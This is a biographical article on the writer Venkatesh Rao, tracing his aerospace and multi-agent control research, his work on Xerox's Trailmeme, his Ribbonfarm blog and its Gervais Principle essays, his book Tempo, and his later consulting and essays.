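# Venkatesh Rao: from aerospace engineering to Ribbonfarm, Contraptions and independent writing

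## Engineering research at Michigan, Cornell and Xerox, 1997–2011

Venkatesh Rao (born 1974) is an engineer who became an essayist and management consultant. He founded the blog Ribbonfarm in 2007 and now writes Contraptions, a newsletter with tens of thousands of subscribers. In its profile *Venkatesh Rao*, the Berggruen Institute calls two of his essays internet cult classics: *The Gervais Principle*, about office politics, and *The Premium Mediocre Life of Maya Millennial*, about spending that imitates wealth. People who follow the AI debate know him mainly as a critic of the argument that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. He still writes about AI, and in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses* (Rao, 2026) he criticised the stories that commentators had built around an incident involving OpenAI.

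Before he wrote for a living, Rao had a fairly conventional technical career. SKMurphy's *Venkatesh Rao Thought Provoking on Tempo at Bootstrapper Breakfast*, a note on a 2011 event for startup founders, summarizes it as a PhD, a postdoc, a startup and an industrial laboratory. The CV on Rao's own website is the fullest record, and papers, patents and press reports support much of it, but not all.

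Rao received a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay in 1997. He then took a master's (1999) and a doctorate in aerospace engineering at the University of Michigan, specialising in systems and control. Control theory is the mathematics of making a machine behave as its designer wants, usually by measuring what it does and correcting it. His first papers there, with D. S. Bernstein, dealt with controlling a single system. One compared a dozen controllers on the double integrator, a textbook model of an object moving along a line, in which a force sets the acceleration and integrating twice gives the position. The comparison was made under "off-nominal" conditions, which differ from those a controller is tuned for.

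Between September 2000 and August 2001, Rao took a break from research to work as a manager at Sulekha.com in Austin, Texas, where by his own account he was the first employee. Founder Thesis, a podcast that interviewed the company's founder, Satya Prabhakar, describes the early site as a community and classifieds platform for Indians in the United States. The host says the site started in 2002, after Rao had left, so one of the dates must be wrong. Rao's dates look more reliable because he gives months, while the host was making a passing remark in an introduction.

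### Team formation and breakup

Back at Michigan in September 2001, Rao turned to multi-agent systems, in which several vehicles, robots or programs must coordinate to do a task. Pierre Kabamba supervised his dissertation, "Team Formation and Breakup in Multiagent Systems". Rao asked whether agents should be a team at a given moment and, if so, when the team should dissolve. These questions come before the ones that most planning methods for groups of vehicles address. According to *Collaborative Common Path Planning in Large Graphs* (Teichteil-Koenigsbuch and Poveda, 2020), most such methods either keep the vehicles from colliding or coordinate them towards a common objective, such as building a formation.

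His main application was a telescope made of several spacecraft. An interferometer combines the light that separate telescopes collect, and the smallest angle it can resolve is roughly the light's wavelength divided by the distance between the telescopes. For visible light of 500 nanometres, two craft a kilometre apart can resolve about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians, about the angular width of Jupiter seen from 33 light years away. A single mirror a kilometre across would be impractical, so engineers proposed constellations of telescopes sharing one circular orbit around the Earth to make images of planets around other stars.

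Each observation by an observatory like this ties up some of its craft for a while. Four craft can form six pairs, so a scheduler has to decide which pair observes which star next, and whether a newly freed craft should join an available partner or wait for a better-placed one. Rao and Kabamba designed a family of scheduling algorithms called MixTeam and tested a range of them in simulation. In these simulations, well-designed learning mechanisms shortened the observation schedule by up to 21%. Rao and Kabamba also found that the arrangement of the craft in orbit forces trade-offs among coverage, capacity and utilisation, so no single constellation was best.

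Rao and Kabamba (2003) studied a smaller version of the question, with only two agents, in *Time-optimal graph traversal for two agents*. They asked when and how autonomous agents should travel in formation. The agents move over a graph, a network of points joined by arcs, and aim to finish the journey in the least time. A joint velocity constraint links them, so how fast one agent may go depends on what the other is doing. Rao and Kabamba formulated this as an optimisation problem and solved it, which gave them a way to construct the best trajectories for formation travel.

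Two cyclists, with invented numbers, show what is at stake. Suppose each rides at 30 km/h alone and at 40 km/h when they shelter in each other's slipstream. Each has a direct road of 60 km, which takes two hours. Each could instead ride 9 km to a junction, 48 km together along a shared road, and a last 9 km alone. That route is 6 km longer, but it takes 18 + 72 + 18 = 108 minutes, so both arrive 12 minutes sooner. Write *v* for the solo speed, *w* for the speed together, *s* for the length of the shared stretch and *x* for the extra distance. Formation travel then saves time when

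*x* < *s*(1 − *v*/*w*).

The right-hand side is 48 × (1 − 30/40) = 12 km, and the 6 km detour is well below that limit. If the shared stretch is cut to 20 km and the detour stays the same, the limit drops to 5 km, so the riders should travel separately.

If one cyclist gets to the junction 15 minutes before the other, the wait is longer than the 12 minutes that riding together saves each of them. The early rider would do better alone on the direct road, while the late one still gains from company. If the goal is to minimize their combined time, they should still ride together, because they save 24 minutes and lose 15. So the answer to "when is formation travel beneficial?" depends partly on whose time the planner counts, and two agents with separate interests could reasonably disagree.

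The same structure appears wherever travelling together is cheaper than travelling alone. Teichteil-Koenigsbuch and Poveda, who worked at Airbus, studied it for aircraft. A following plane can gain lift from the vortex created by the leader's wings, so it needs less thrust and burns less fuel. Their planner chooses where the two aircraft meet and part, whereas most work on ride sharing fixes these points beforehand. It also adjusts each aircraft's speed so that they reach the meeting point together. Their exact method treats the pair as one traveller through a much larger graph, in which every point records both positions. It finds the best solution but becomes impractical on large networks. Their faster method chooses the meeting and parting points first and then the timing, but its solutions are somewhat worse.

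The Airbus researchers believed they were the first to attempt the problem on graphs. Rao and Kabamba had solved at least a close relative of it seventeen years earlier, using travel time where Airbus used a general cost. The earlier work seems not to have become widely known. The mathematics portal MaRDI lists one publication citing the 2006 journal version, *Optimal two-agent coordination for graph traversal*, though such a portal probably misses much of the engineering literature.

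Sources differ on when Rao finished his PhD. His CV gives 2004, while the Berggruen Institute and Devcon, an Ethereum developer conference, give 2003, the latter on its speaker page *Venkatesh Rao*. According to the CV, his time as a doctoral candidate ended in December 2003 and his next job began in January 2004, so he probably completed the work at the end of 2003 and received the degree the following year. A later paper of his also dates the dissertation to 2004, which makes that the better date for the degree.

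### Patch models at Cornell

Rao then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University from January 2004 to July 2006, under the engineer Raffaello D'Andrea. The project, "Cooperative Control of Adversarial Multi-Vehicle Systems", dealt with combat. The problem was more about how much detail a commander can handle than about who should team up with whom. A person or program directing many vehicles cannot plan a mission while also working out how each vehicle gets around each obstacle.

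In *Encapsulated path planning for abstraction-based control of multi-vehicle systems* (2006), Rao, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues separated decision-making from path planning. The decision-making part of the system uses a patch model, a simplified description of the space, and can partly or wholly ignore obstacles, uncertain observations and the way the vehicles handle. A path planner then turns its decisions into movement. For example, an operator could order a team to hold the area east of a camp and leave the routes to the planner. This only works if the simplified description is not misleading. An area split by an impassable wall would make a poor patch, since a vehicle could be in it and still have no way to reach the other half. Rao and his colleagues therefore set out conditions that a domain should meet before the method is used on it.

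The approach would suit one operator in charge of many vehicles, but Rao and D'Andrea presented it more broadly, for command systems with several decision points that need a shared picture of events. *Patch Models and Their Applications to Multivehicle Command and Control* (2007) formally specified the approach and described a prototype called Patchworks. Each decision point can keep more than one model of the situation, and the system can revise a mission plan quickly. They tested it on a simulated mission in which two teams defend a camp against an attacking team. The test is decent evidence that the formalism can express and run this kind of fight, but weak evidence about real vehicles, whose sensors and radios fail in ways a simulation may leave out.

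### Xerox and Trailmeme

By the time the Patchworks paper came out in June 2007, Rao had been at Xerox for most of a year. The paper lists his address as the Xerox Wilson Center for Research & Technology in Webster, New York, near Rochester. In his CV, Rao describes the Webster centre as "now part of PARC", referring to a later change in how Xerox organised its research. He did not work at PARC itself, the Palo Alto Research Center in California, where engineers developed the laser printer and much of the graphical desktop.

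Rao worked at Xerox from August 2006 to February 2011 as a senior researcher and entrepreneur-in-residence, a title companies give to someone meant to build a new business from the inside. His research included projects on managing facilities and fleets. In 2009 the Rochester Engineering Society named him its young engineer of the year. As entrepreneur-in-residence, he led the early development of two web products, Contineo and Trailmeme. Trailmeme is much better documented.

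Trailmeme let people make paths through the web for others to follow. In *Xerox trails*, Rao, Vandervort and Silverstein (2010) described a trail as a digital object that gathers online material into an annotated narrative, which need not have a fixed order. Users could also turn a trail into a printable document, which may help explain why Xerox, a copier company, funded the project. The idea came partly from the Memex, a desk-sized machine that the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. Readers would use it to link documents into trails and share them.

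The maker of a trail installed a browser toolbar, saved pages while surfing and arranged them into a visual map, according to Roe's *Xerox-backed Trailmeme Offers Social Publishing and Future Collaboration*. Readers didn't need the toolbar. They moved from page to page with a bar at the top of the browser window, or jumped around by clicking links. Trailmeme measured a trail's popularity by how many times people had "walked" it (VentureBeat, 2010). On a mailing list for WordPress developers, someone compared the system to the Choose Your Own Adventure books, in which the reader picks what happens next. Rao replied that this was the perfect metaphor, and that the idea suited the web better than it had ever suited paper (quoted in scribu, *Testing needed for WordTrails plugin from Xerox*, 2009).

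Rao tested Trailmeme on his own blog. In October 2009, in the Ribbonfarm post *Hello to Slashdotters, Gervais Principle Follow-Ups*, he pointed a rush of new visitors to a "Best of Ribbonfarm" trail and mentioned that his team at Xerox had built the plugin behind it. Trailmeme went into private beta late that year. The public beta opened in September 2010 at DEMOfall, a conference for product launches, according to World of Print's *A New Kind of Web Publishing* (2010).

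SiliconANGLE's *Xerox-Incubated TrailMeme Launches, Reducing Real-Time Anxiety* (2010) identified Rao as project manager. He told the site that Trailmeme should reduce people's anxiety about real-time information. The reviewer liked the tools but could not find a clear audience for them, thought the concept was not exactly new, and expected competition from Mozilla and Google. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Roe said how many users Trailmeme had. Presenting at DEMOfall is also weak evidence of demand, since VentureBeat disclosed that the companies it selected paid a fee to present.

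SKMurphy says Rao "founded" trailmeme.com. In his own CV, Rao claims only to have "led early development", which fits better with a product that a Xerox team built and Xerox owned. The service was still running in March 2012, a year after Rao left Xerox to work for himself, when Kehoe (2012) recommended it in *Let's Forge a Trail Together* on a Xerox blog. Kehoe, a researcher at the company, had been looking up cold and flu symptoms and wanted a way to share the results with other people running the same search.

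Rao is also an inventor on six US patents from the Xerox years:

| Year | US patent | Subject | Co-inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7,987,051 | Working out the average walking distance to a service | Gnanasambandam, Sharma |
| 2011 | 8,086,501 | Marketplaces for creative collaboration | None |
| 2012 | 8,321,382 | Validating aggregate documents | Vandervort, Silverstein |
| 2013 | 8,533,582 | Finding and organising content through trails | Silverstein, Reid, Vandervort |
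| 2013 | 8,538,833 | Paying people for reports so that they report truthfully | Dance, Zoeter, Sun |
| 2014 | 8,856,645 | Generating formatted documents from collected content | Vandervort, Silverstein, Allers |

Three of the six came out of the small group that wrote the *Xerox trails* paper. The patent on truthful reporting differs most from the others and is perhaps the most interesting idea. It describes a way to pay for information that the buyer cannot check immediately, basing the payment for one report on later reports. Someone who expects later reporters to describe the same facts therefore has a reason to be honest. The trail patent, *Trail-based data content discovery, organization, and processing* (Rao, Reid and colleagues, 2013), belongs to Xerox Corporation, so the invention stayed with the company when Rao left.

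## Ribbonfarm and The Gervais Principle, 2007–2013

Rao started Ribbonfarm in July 2007, about a year into his job at Xerox. It began as a crude WordPress site, according to Ribbonfarm's *History*, and took its name from the farms of eighteenth-century Detroit. Each farm was a strip two or three miles long with only 200 to 300 yards of riverfront, a layout the French governor used to settle disputes over water. Rao thought a blog similarly tried to get a thin slice of the web's river of attention.

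Until 2019 the blog's tagline was "experiments in refactored perception". Programmers refactor code by reorganising its internal structure without changing what it does. Rao called the phrase a geek joke about trying to see the world differently by rewiring the software in your head through writing. Some readers took it quite seriously, and *Interview with Venkatesh Rao* (Therrien, 2021) presented the whole blog as dedicated to the practice of refactoring. Rao himself was more modest in 2009, when he told new readers that he tried hard to find a fresh angle on whatever he wrote about.

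He also warned those readers that the blog had no real focus. Ribbonfarm's *Highlights Tour* lists essays on the hyperlink, container shipping and collective attention, all from three weeks of July 2009. One theme did recur, which Ribbonfarm's *The Rust Age (2007-2012)* describes as amateur sociology by an engineer "determined to find fault with collectives". This is a little surprising, because his dissertation was about when to form a team. He posted once or twice a week, usually at 1,500 to 2,000 words, and reviewed a lot of books. Ribbonfarm's *For New Readers* gives a total of 1,133 posts and nearly two million words by the time the blog closed in 2024, or roughly 1,750 words a post.

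Rao's 2010 Ribbonfarm essay *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* is a good example of his method. It draws on *Seeing Like a State*, in which the scholar James C. Scott describes how governments simplify societies so that officials can count, tax and control them. In one of Scott's examples, German officials who cared only about revenue could not make sense of a wild, mixed forest, so foresters gradually replaced it with orderly stands of the highest-yielding trees, and the problems of monoculture followed. Rao reduced the book to a recipe: look at a complicated reality, fail to understand it, blame the reality for being irrational, design a tidy replacement, impose it by force and watch it fail. The recipe does not require a state, and Rao applied it to companies and to people who run their lives by simple formulas. He conceded that time zones and the metric system brought large benefits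 along with local losses, but the recipe does not help a reader tell in advance which simplifications will do more good than harm. The essay has still been a popular introduction to Scott's work, and *Legibility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends it as the shortest possible one.

### Three kinds of employee

Nine months before the legibility essay, Rao took a similar approach to the American version of *The Office*, a television comedy about a paper company's branch in Scranton, Pennsylvania. In *The Gervais Principle, Or The Office According to "The Office"*, Rao (2009) read the show as a serious account of how companies work. He named his theory after Ricky Gervais, who co-created the British original. His starting point was *Company Hierarchy*, a 2004 cartoon by Hugh MacLeod that shows a firm as a pyramid with Sociopaths at the top, the Clueless in the middle and Losers at the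 bottom. Rao kept MacLeod's labels but defined them himself.

Losers have lost economically, though they may be popular. They have given up the chance of wealth and independence for a steady wage, and they produce more value than they receive in pay. They are loyal to particular people but not to the firm. Sociopaths want to control their own fate. They join and leave firms when it suits them, and they make decisions, such as layoffs, that other people find too frightening or cruel. The Clueless believe in the company. They stay loyal to it even when its leaders have shown them no loyalty, and they usually stay until someone forces them out.

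Under the Gervais Principle, Sociopaths knowingly act in their own interest when they decide whom to promote. They move over-performing Losers into middle management, where those Losers become the Clueless, groom some under-performing Losers to be Sociopaths, and leave the Losers who do the bare minimum where they are.

Rao uses the bargain that Losers have made to explain why anyone would promote the best workers in order to exploit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sales job pays $50,000 and that ordinary work in it is worth $70,000 to the firm. A salesperson who brings in $100,000 for the same pay gives away $50,000 a year instead of $20,000. Unless the salesperson quickly demands more money or power, a Sociopath will conclude that this person does not know their own value and would probably accept other bad bargains.

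Michael Scott, the branch manager, is Rao's main example. He was a star salesman but is a terrible manager. He goes 14 years without negotiating a better deal. Then Darryl, a warehouse worker, discovers that the raise he wants would take him above Michael's salary, so he coaches Michael to ask for more in order to get his own raise. The executives know that Michael is incompetent. But when a plan to merge two branches goes wrong, they leave him in charge of the combined branch, because this lets them claim a short-term success and gives them time to escape the consequences.

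Ryan, the intern who becomes a salesman, is the under-performer. He finds out early that he cannot sell, and he looks for an opening instead of trying to improve. When a senior job comes up at headquarters, he gets it ahead of Michael and two more experienced colleagues. He then runs an unsuccessful online sales project, falsifies the accounts and is arrested. Rao put this down to inexperience. A more skilful Sociopath would have seen the failure coming and promoted someone like Michael to take over the project and take the blame.

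Stanley does the minimum and saves his energy for crossword puzzles. When Ryan suggests forming a chain to move boxes faster in the warehouse, Stanley calls it a "run-out-the-clock situation". Rao considered doing the minimum rational, since working harder would only worsen Stanley's bargain, while working less would get him fired unless he also schemed his way upwards. Most under-performers don't scheme, and Rao expected firms to sack them.

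Rao thought the arrangement was cynical but fairly efficient. A Sociopath with an idea recruits a few Losers, and as the firm grows it needs a Clueless layer to keep relations between the leaders and the producers from breaking down. Later the returns shrink, the Sociopaths and Losers leave, and the Clueless run what remains until it collapses.

Two older jokes about management cover similar ground. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed Rao's book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, placed the three in a sequence of increasing cynicism:

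| Principle | Who becomes a middle manager | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Peter (Laurence Peter, 1969) | People who did well in the job below | Firms keep promoting people until they reach a job they cannot do |
| Dilbert (Scott Adams, 1995) | The least competent | Firms want them away from the real work |
| Gervais (Rao, 2009) | People who over-perform | Sociopaths want loyal managers who will absorb blame |

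Rao rejected the Peter Principle because he thought executives weren't that stupid and companies had too few senior jobs for everyone to keep rising. But both Peter and Rao predict that the best salesperson in the office will become a manager, and possibly a bad one. They differ over whether her bosses foresee this, and over whether some of the worst salespeople end up running the company. A case like Michael's therefore fits both theories, and Ryan's is much more useful for choosing between them.

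### Language, arrested development and status

In the five later parts, Rao tries to explain why the three groups behave as they do. Part II is about language. According to a reader's summary, *Posturetalk, Powertalk, Babytalk and Gametalk (The Gervais Principle II)*, Sociopaths use Powertalk with one another, Losers use Gametalk among themselves, and the Clueless use Posturetalk with everybody. Sociopaths and Losers answer the Clueless in Babytalk, which sounds like Posturetalk to them. Michael fills his speech with business phrases because he is trying to copy Powertalk. He doesn't notice that it is a code the executives use to humour him while communicating with each other.

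Rao turned to psychology in Ribbonfarm's *The Gervais Principle III* (2010). He argued that strengths, more than weaknesses, stop people from maturing. A child who is praised heavily at one stage becomes addicted to that kind of praise and keeps looking for it as an adult. Mediocre people get less praise, so they move on. In this account, Michael wants applause for performing, like a small child, his deputy Dwight wants badges from teachers, and Andy, a salesman, wants to sit with the cool kids.

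The same part introduces the "curse of development", the idea that when one person is slightly more mature than another, the more mature one usually loses their exchanges. In Rao's example, Phyllis tries to comfort Dwight after the woman he loves gets engaged to Andy. Dwight takes what he can from the conversation and then tells Phyllis, who is eating lettuce, that her lunch is fattening. A conversation can go only as deep as the shallower person can follow, so Dwight moves it to healthy living, where he feels confident and she does not. Rao also used the curse to explain why Michael, the least mature of the three Clueless men, ranks above the other two. His reading of the scene is ingenious, but he cheerfully admitted that he was crudely over-simplifying developmental psychology.

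Part IV returns to the idea of legibility to explain status among Losers. As Alexander summarizes it, a group of friends stays together by making its members hard to rank. Pam is the artist and Kevin is the one with a band, so nobody has to decide which of them is doing better. If everyone could see exact ranks, people would refuse to join lower-ranked groups, and groups would refuse lower-ranked people, so hardly any group could form. Teasing helps to keep the ranks blurred. Rao also sorted jokes by who tells them. A Loser joke needs a joker, a victim and an audience to award the point. Two Clueless people will trade insults with no audience, although neither has any status to gain, and a Sociopath jokes for his own amusement.

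Part V, "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", describes how Sociopaths avoid blame. The simplest method is to put a Clueless manager in charge of a risky plan. The Sociopath takes credit for the idea and for choosing the manager if the plan works, and blames the manager for bungling it if it fails. In a large company, Sociopaths can use committees and procedures for the same purpose, with much less chance that anyone will notice.

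Rao finished the series on 16 May 2013, as the American show was ending, with *The Gervais Principle VI*. By then he had moved far from a rule that a personnel department could check, and his subject was the Sociopath's inner life. The Sociopath first gives up on morality, then on the idea that the universe is kind or that effort reliably brings reward, and finally on ultimate meaning. Other people look to him to supply meaning for them. Losers, for example, settle disputes according to their feelings and neglect the money. In one episode the support staff resent the salespeople's commissions. Rao noted that a share of the commissions or a thank-you party would heal the rift equally well, but the party leaves the salespeople far richer.

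### From Slashdot to an ebook

Part I appeared on 7 October 2009. A week later Slashdot, a large technology news site, linked to it in *Explaining Corporate Culture Through "The Office"* (2009), which drew 224 comments. The visitors overloaded Ribbonfarm's server for a couple of hours and broke the blog's records for traffic and comments. Rao was already writing *Tempo*, a book about individual decisions, and had written the essay to explore ideas for a follow-up on group decisions. He hadn't decided whether to write sequels to the essay, but readers wanted more, so he published part II on 11 November. Slashdot linked to that as well, in *The Languages of "The Office"*.

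The essay also had readers outside technology circles. In *The Office*, a contributor to the legal site Slaw was unsure how good the thinking was but had kept thinking about it for days. By 2013 another blogger had written a long series about the theory, and *Gervais / MacLeod 19* applied it to the prices large companies pay for small startups.

Rao published the series as an ebook in September 2013, alongside *Be Slightly Evil: A Playbook for Sociopaths*, a collection from an email newsletter on workplace politics he had run since 2010. They cost $3.99 and $2.99. He also offered a 90-minute online workshop on the Gervais Principle for up to eight people, at $95 per person. In *Rough Books for Roughening School*, Rao presented all this as the start of a "roughening school" for business, the opposite of a finishing school.

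### Is it true?

The theory's obvious weakness is its evidence. Comedy writers choose incidents because they are funny, so the show can illustrate a theory about companies but cannot do much to support it. Many readers recognised their own workplaces, and the Slashdot item said the analysis made sense of things that had mystified its writer in corporate America. This is some evidence for the theory, but not all the anecdotes in the comments fit its claim that companies promote people for over-performing. One commenter said his firm promoted people who did exactly what the boss told them, and another blamed nepotism.

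The principle fits even The Office imperfectly. It implies that Dwight, who over-performs, should be in line for management, but Rao wrote in 2009 that Dwight wasn't good enough at deluding himself ever to be promoted. The scriptwriters made him branch manager in the final season, which fits the rule better than Rao's exception did. But a theory that could explain either outcome predicts little about Dwight's career.

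Alexander proposed testing the idea by finding out how top executives in businesses that measure performance well, such as sales firms or investment banks, did in their first year. He expected most of them to have been normal or strong performers, and said that a record of early under-performance would change his mind considerably, but he could not find the data. The test can work even though Rao expects most under-performers to lose their jobs. If a tenth of new recruits under-performed and early results had no bearing on who rose, about a tenth of the eventual executives would come from that group. For Rao to be right, the share would have to be clearly higher, while the ordinary view that firms reward good work implies that it would be lower.

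Executives who arrive from other companies would complicate the count, and are also a problem for the theory. In the comments on Ribbonfarm's *The Genealogy of the Gervais Principle*, Rao said that it applies only to organisations where people can move up and where few people enter or leave compared with the number who move within. But Part I describes an economy of job-hopping, mergers and layoffs, in which Sociopaths come and go as they please. Few modern companies seem likely to meet his condition.

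In the genealogy post, Rao looks for support in older writers. The management theorist Peter Drucker told of three stonecutters, one earning a living, one doing the best stonecutting in the country, and one building a cathedral. Rao matched the proud craftsman to the Clueless. He also cited a German general, Kurt von Hammerstein-Equord, who wanted clever and lazy officers for the highest commands. These parallels suggest that Rao was not the first to notice something similar, but he collected them after he had the theory, and the fit is loose. The general thought stupid, industrious officers were a menace and should be removed immediately, whereas companies in Rao's theory find a use for deluded hard workers.

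Alexander also doubted the three types. He found bits of himself in all of them, so none seemed a good match. Rao says in one sentence of the book that everyone has some of each. Alexander replied that this would be true of any three made-up types, and invented Green, Red and Blue personalities to show this. He also doubted that most top executives had gone through a dark awakening, since many seemed to have had rich parents and done well at school.

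Other critics objected to the word "sociopath" or to the theory's morality. Rao had answered such objections in 2009, saying that the first essay was descriptive, not prescriptive, and that he thought the situation it described was about as good as it gets. In Ribbonfarm's *Morality, Compassion and the Sociopath*, he called his thesis amoral. A Sociopath in his sense distrusts groups and takes personal responsibility for a private moral code, which may be good or evil, so Gandhi and Hitler both qualify. Rao counted himself as one by that definition. He kept the word because he thought MacLeod's cartoon was too good to give up and because distrust of the group was the trait he meant.

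Rao's reply about the word "Sociopath" is reasonable if readers remember its special meaning. His claim to be merely descriptive is harder to accept, because in the same post he wrote that more Sociopaths would be a good thing, since more people would take moral responsibility for themselves. When a commenter suggested that he was attaching every quality he admired to one name, Rao agreed that he was constructing the Sociopath as an idealised "perfect human". He later sold a playbook for Sociopaths. A reader could accept every factual claim in the series and still reject that ideal, for instance by thinking that Stanley has made a sensible choice about his life.

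In a friendly joke, Alexander's review calls Rao a "postrationalist heresiarch", or leader of a heresy. The rationalists are an online community, centred on LessWrong, that tries to improve human reasoning. "Postrationalist" is a loose label for writers who grew up around that community and reject its faith in explicit reasoning as the main guide to life. Alexander liked much of the book and thought it explained its ideas far more clearly than the psychoanalysis it resembled. He valued the questions it prompted more than the typology, such as which rewards a person is addicted to, or how a bureaucracy steers blame away from its leaders. The book made him more aware of status and approval for a little while, which he compared to reading Nietzsche as a freshman and vaguely feeling, for a few weeks, that you ought to be the *Übermensch*.

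## Independent work from Tempo to the Yak Collective, 2011–2020

On 1 March 2011, Rao announced that he had left Xerox and now worked for himself. He had no pressing reason to leave. In Ribbonfarm's *Where the Wild Thoughts Are*, he wrote that the job had given him autonomy, interesting colleagues and a steady income. But he could now hand over Trailmeme gracefully, and his first book was nearly finished. He had savings for a few months, a modest job writing for a new site called The Brain Yard, and one consulting client, a startup that wanted a few hours a week. He compared his business plan to that of the gnomes in the cartoon South Park, who steal underpants and expect a profit without knowing how one will lead to the other.

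When another blogger argued that the future of blogs was paid access, Rao decided that Ribbonfarm and his Be Slightly Evil email list would stay free, with no paywalls, premium content or members-only communities. His business would support the blog, which would not exist to drum up business. He said this was not altruism, because he depended on comments and emails from strangers for ideas and thought that charging for access would cut off the supply. Readers would pay only for what he made out of the ideas, such as books and consulting. He saw this as a bet that could fail, in which case he would go back to a salary. A day later he told a commenter that the small products he wanted to build might never pay, while a couple of dull jobs would bring in money immediately.

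### Tempo

That spring Rao published the book himself, as *Tempo* (Rao, 2011). It grew out of his research on command and control. He told Farnam Street's *The Knowledge Project Ep. #7* that he had written it almost entirely for himself, because his academic papers left out the part he had most enjoyed, which was thinking about how people actually make decisions. He had also taught a course on the subject at Cornell. According to Boing Boing's *Tempo* (2011), his students found the course entertaining but disjointed, and the book was his attempt to put the ideas in order.

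Ribbonfarm's *Tempo Glossary* defines tempo as the characteristic rhythms of decision-making in the life of a person or organisation, coloured by emotion and energy. People make too many small decisions to think about each one, but Rao argued that they can notice the rhythm and change it. For example, if a manager saves news about a competitor for the next weekly meeting, her colleagues will treat it as routine, but if she sends a burst of emails and calls a special meeting, they will treat it as urgent. According to Taylor Pearson's published extracts from the book, Rao thought this choice affected the urgency of the response more than the news itself did. A manager can therefore make colleagues complacent about a real threat, or panic them about a trivial one, even if everything she tells them is true.

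In the textbook method of making decisions, which Rao called calculative rationality, a person lists the options, works out what each would bring and picks the best. Rao objected that this only works for someone who already understands the situation well enough to list the options, and that in an unfamiliar situation people first need a story about what is going on. His alternative, narrative rationality, means acting in ways that fit the most compelling and elegant story you can improvise about events as they unfold. He defined it broadly enough to include calculation.

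His model of such a story is the Double Freytag triangle, named after Gustav Freytag, who drew the plot of a play as a rise and a fall. Rao's version rises and falls twice, and its height represents the disorder in a person's understanding. In an invented example, a woman takes over a failing bakery, and at first everything she learns confuses her more. The bread is good, the accounts are terrible, and customers ask for cakes that nobody buys. Then she notices that a queue forms before eight in the morning and almost nobody comes after two, and she realizes that the bakery's real customers are commuters. Rao called this kind of insight a "cheap trick", because it makes many facts fit together at once and promises a large return for little effort.

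Her confusion falls as she works out that she should open earlier, drop the cakes and close after lunch. A calmer period of new routines follows, until problems build up again. She then has to make what Rao called the heavy lift, which means retraining the staff, replacing the oven and borrowing money. Her picture of the business gets messier until the shop reopens and customers decide whether she was right. Afterwards she tells the story with a moral about serving people in a hurry, and she will probably carry that moral into her next business, whether or not it applies there.

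The baker could have used a spreadsheet to compare opening hours, but only after she had thought of the shop as a business for commuters, which counts in Rao's favour. But a compelling, elegant story can still be wrong. The queue may have formed only because roadworks had closed a rival shop. Rao accepted that stories cause biases and recommended ironic scepticism as a defence. Scepticism may lead the baker to doubt her story, but she would still have to count customers to find out whether to drop it.

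### The debt to John Boyd

Some readers connected *Tempo* with John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Boyd wanted to get inside an opponent's loop, so that the situation changed before the opponent had made sense of the last move.

Boyd influenced Rao mostly indirectly. As a graduate student trained in control theory, Rao had dismissed OODA as an ordinary feedback diagram. In Ribbonfarm's *Tempo and OODA* (2011), he explained that comments on his early chapters made him take another look. The book still has only a couple of passages about OODA, and he did not read Boyd's own documents until the manuscript was nearly done. He was surprised by how much the documents and the manuscript had in common. He thought he must have absorbed many of the ideas at Cornell, where the Air Force sponsored his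 research and he talked to pilots and read military doctrine.

Chet Richards (2011), a writer on Boyd's strategy, praised Rao's *Tempo* in *Tempo — A Review* but disputed its claim that the central idea of OODA was simply to operate at a higher tempo than the opponent. Richards answered that a faster tempo is only one way of getting inside the loop. Rao's sentence was wrong, but the passage around it is better, because it distinguishes tempo from speed and says the aim is to manoeuvre within the opponent's decision cycle. Rao also applied the idea to cooperation, as when a good waiter brings diners what they want before they notice wanting it.

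Rao had come to much the same view by the time Richards posted this version of the review on 25 July 2011. According to SKMurphy, Rao had told a group of startup founders six days earlier that disruption meant taking the right action at the right time, not moving faster. He credited a friend who practised martial arts with explaining the difference to him.

Reviewers found the book stimulating but hard to follow. Cory Doctorow, reviewing it for Boing Boing, gave up halfway through but later finished it because he kept bringing it up in conversation. He called it perhaps the most fascinating book he had read whose thesis he couldn't entirely grasp. Richards noted that it goes pages with hardly a mention of tempo.

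### Earning a living

Rao spent four weeks of his first summer as a free agent sleeping on couches around California and meeting readers. Some were sponsors, who paid to support the blog and got a signed copy of *Tempo*. Several of them hosted events, and one showed a group of readers around Sausalito's houseboats. By October he was writing for Forbes and Information Week and had spoken about the Gervais Principle at an Economist conference, according to Ribbonfarm's *New Forbes Blog, Economist Video*.

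Most of Rao's income probably came from consulting. In his CV, he reports about 30 corporate clients and some 40,000 monthly visitors to Ribbonfarm. Both figures are probably from about 2018, the date of the latest entries. Ribbonfarm's *Thinking in OODA Loops* (2021) describes how he used a 72-slide presentation on Boyd in this work. He first gave it in 2012 as an informal talk to Boyd enthusiasts. Twice he turned it into a full day for a large group, with exercises on the group's own problems. More often he sent the slides to a client with a leadership problem, and they then discussed one to one how to apply the ideas.

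The ebooks probably didn't earn Rao much. At $3.99 a copy, the Gervais Principle ebook would have had to sell about 12,500 copies a year to bring in $50,000 before the bookseller's share.

### Breaking Smart

Rao's longest work on technology came from a consulting contract. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invited him to spend a month there in 2013. This led to a year-long project in 2014 on the phrase "software is eating the world", which the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had coined in 2011. The firm gave Rao shared rights to part of the work, which he published in July 2015 as 20 essays totaling about 30,000 words. He released them all at once, with an introduction by Andreessen, and started a newsletter with the same name as the collection, a forerunner of Contraptions.

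In the essays, Rao put software in the same class as writing and money, inventions that change how people organise almost everything they do. Because nobody can foresee most of the uses of such an invention, he thought it better to release something rough, watch what people do with it and improve it, as programmers often do, than to design a perfect system in advance. He sided with "Prometheans", who accept that new technology will change how they live, against "pastoralists", who want it to deliver an idealised version of a life they already know. He called his outlook pragmatic optimism.

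Some readers noticed that an investor in software had paid for the research behind *Breaking Smart*, an optimistic account of software. One commenter on Ribbonfarm called the essays a propaganda leaflet that would get salaried workers to burn their savings chasing a dream. Perhaps one in a thousand would succeed, the commenter wrote, and that was where Andreessen came in. Rao replied to two other commenters but not to this one.

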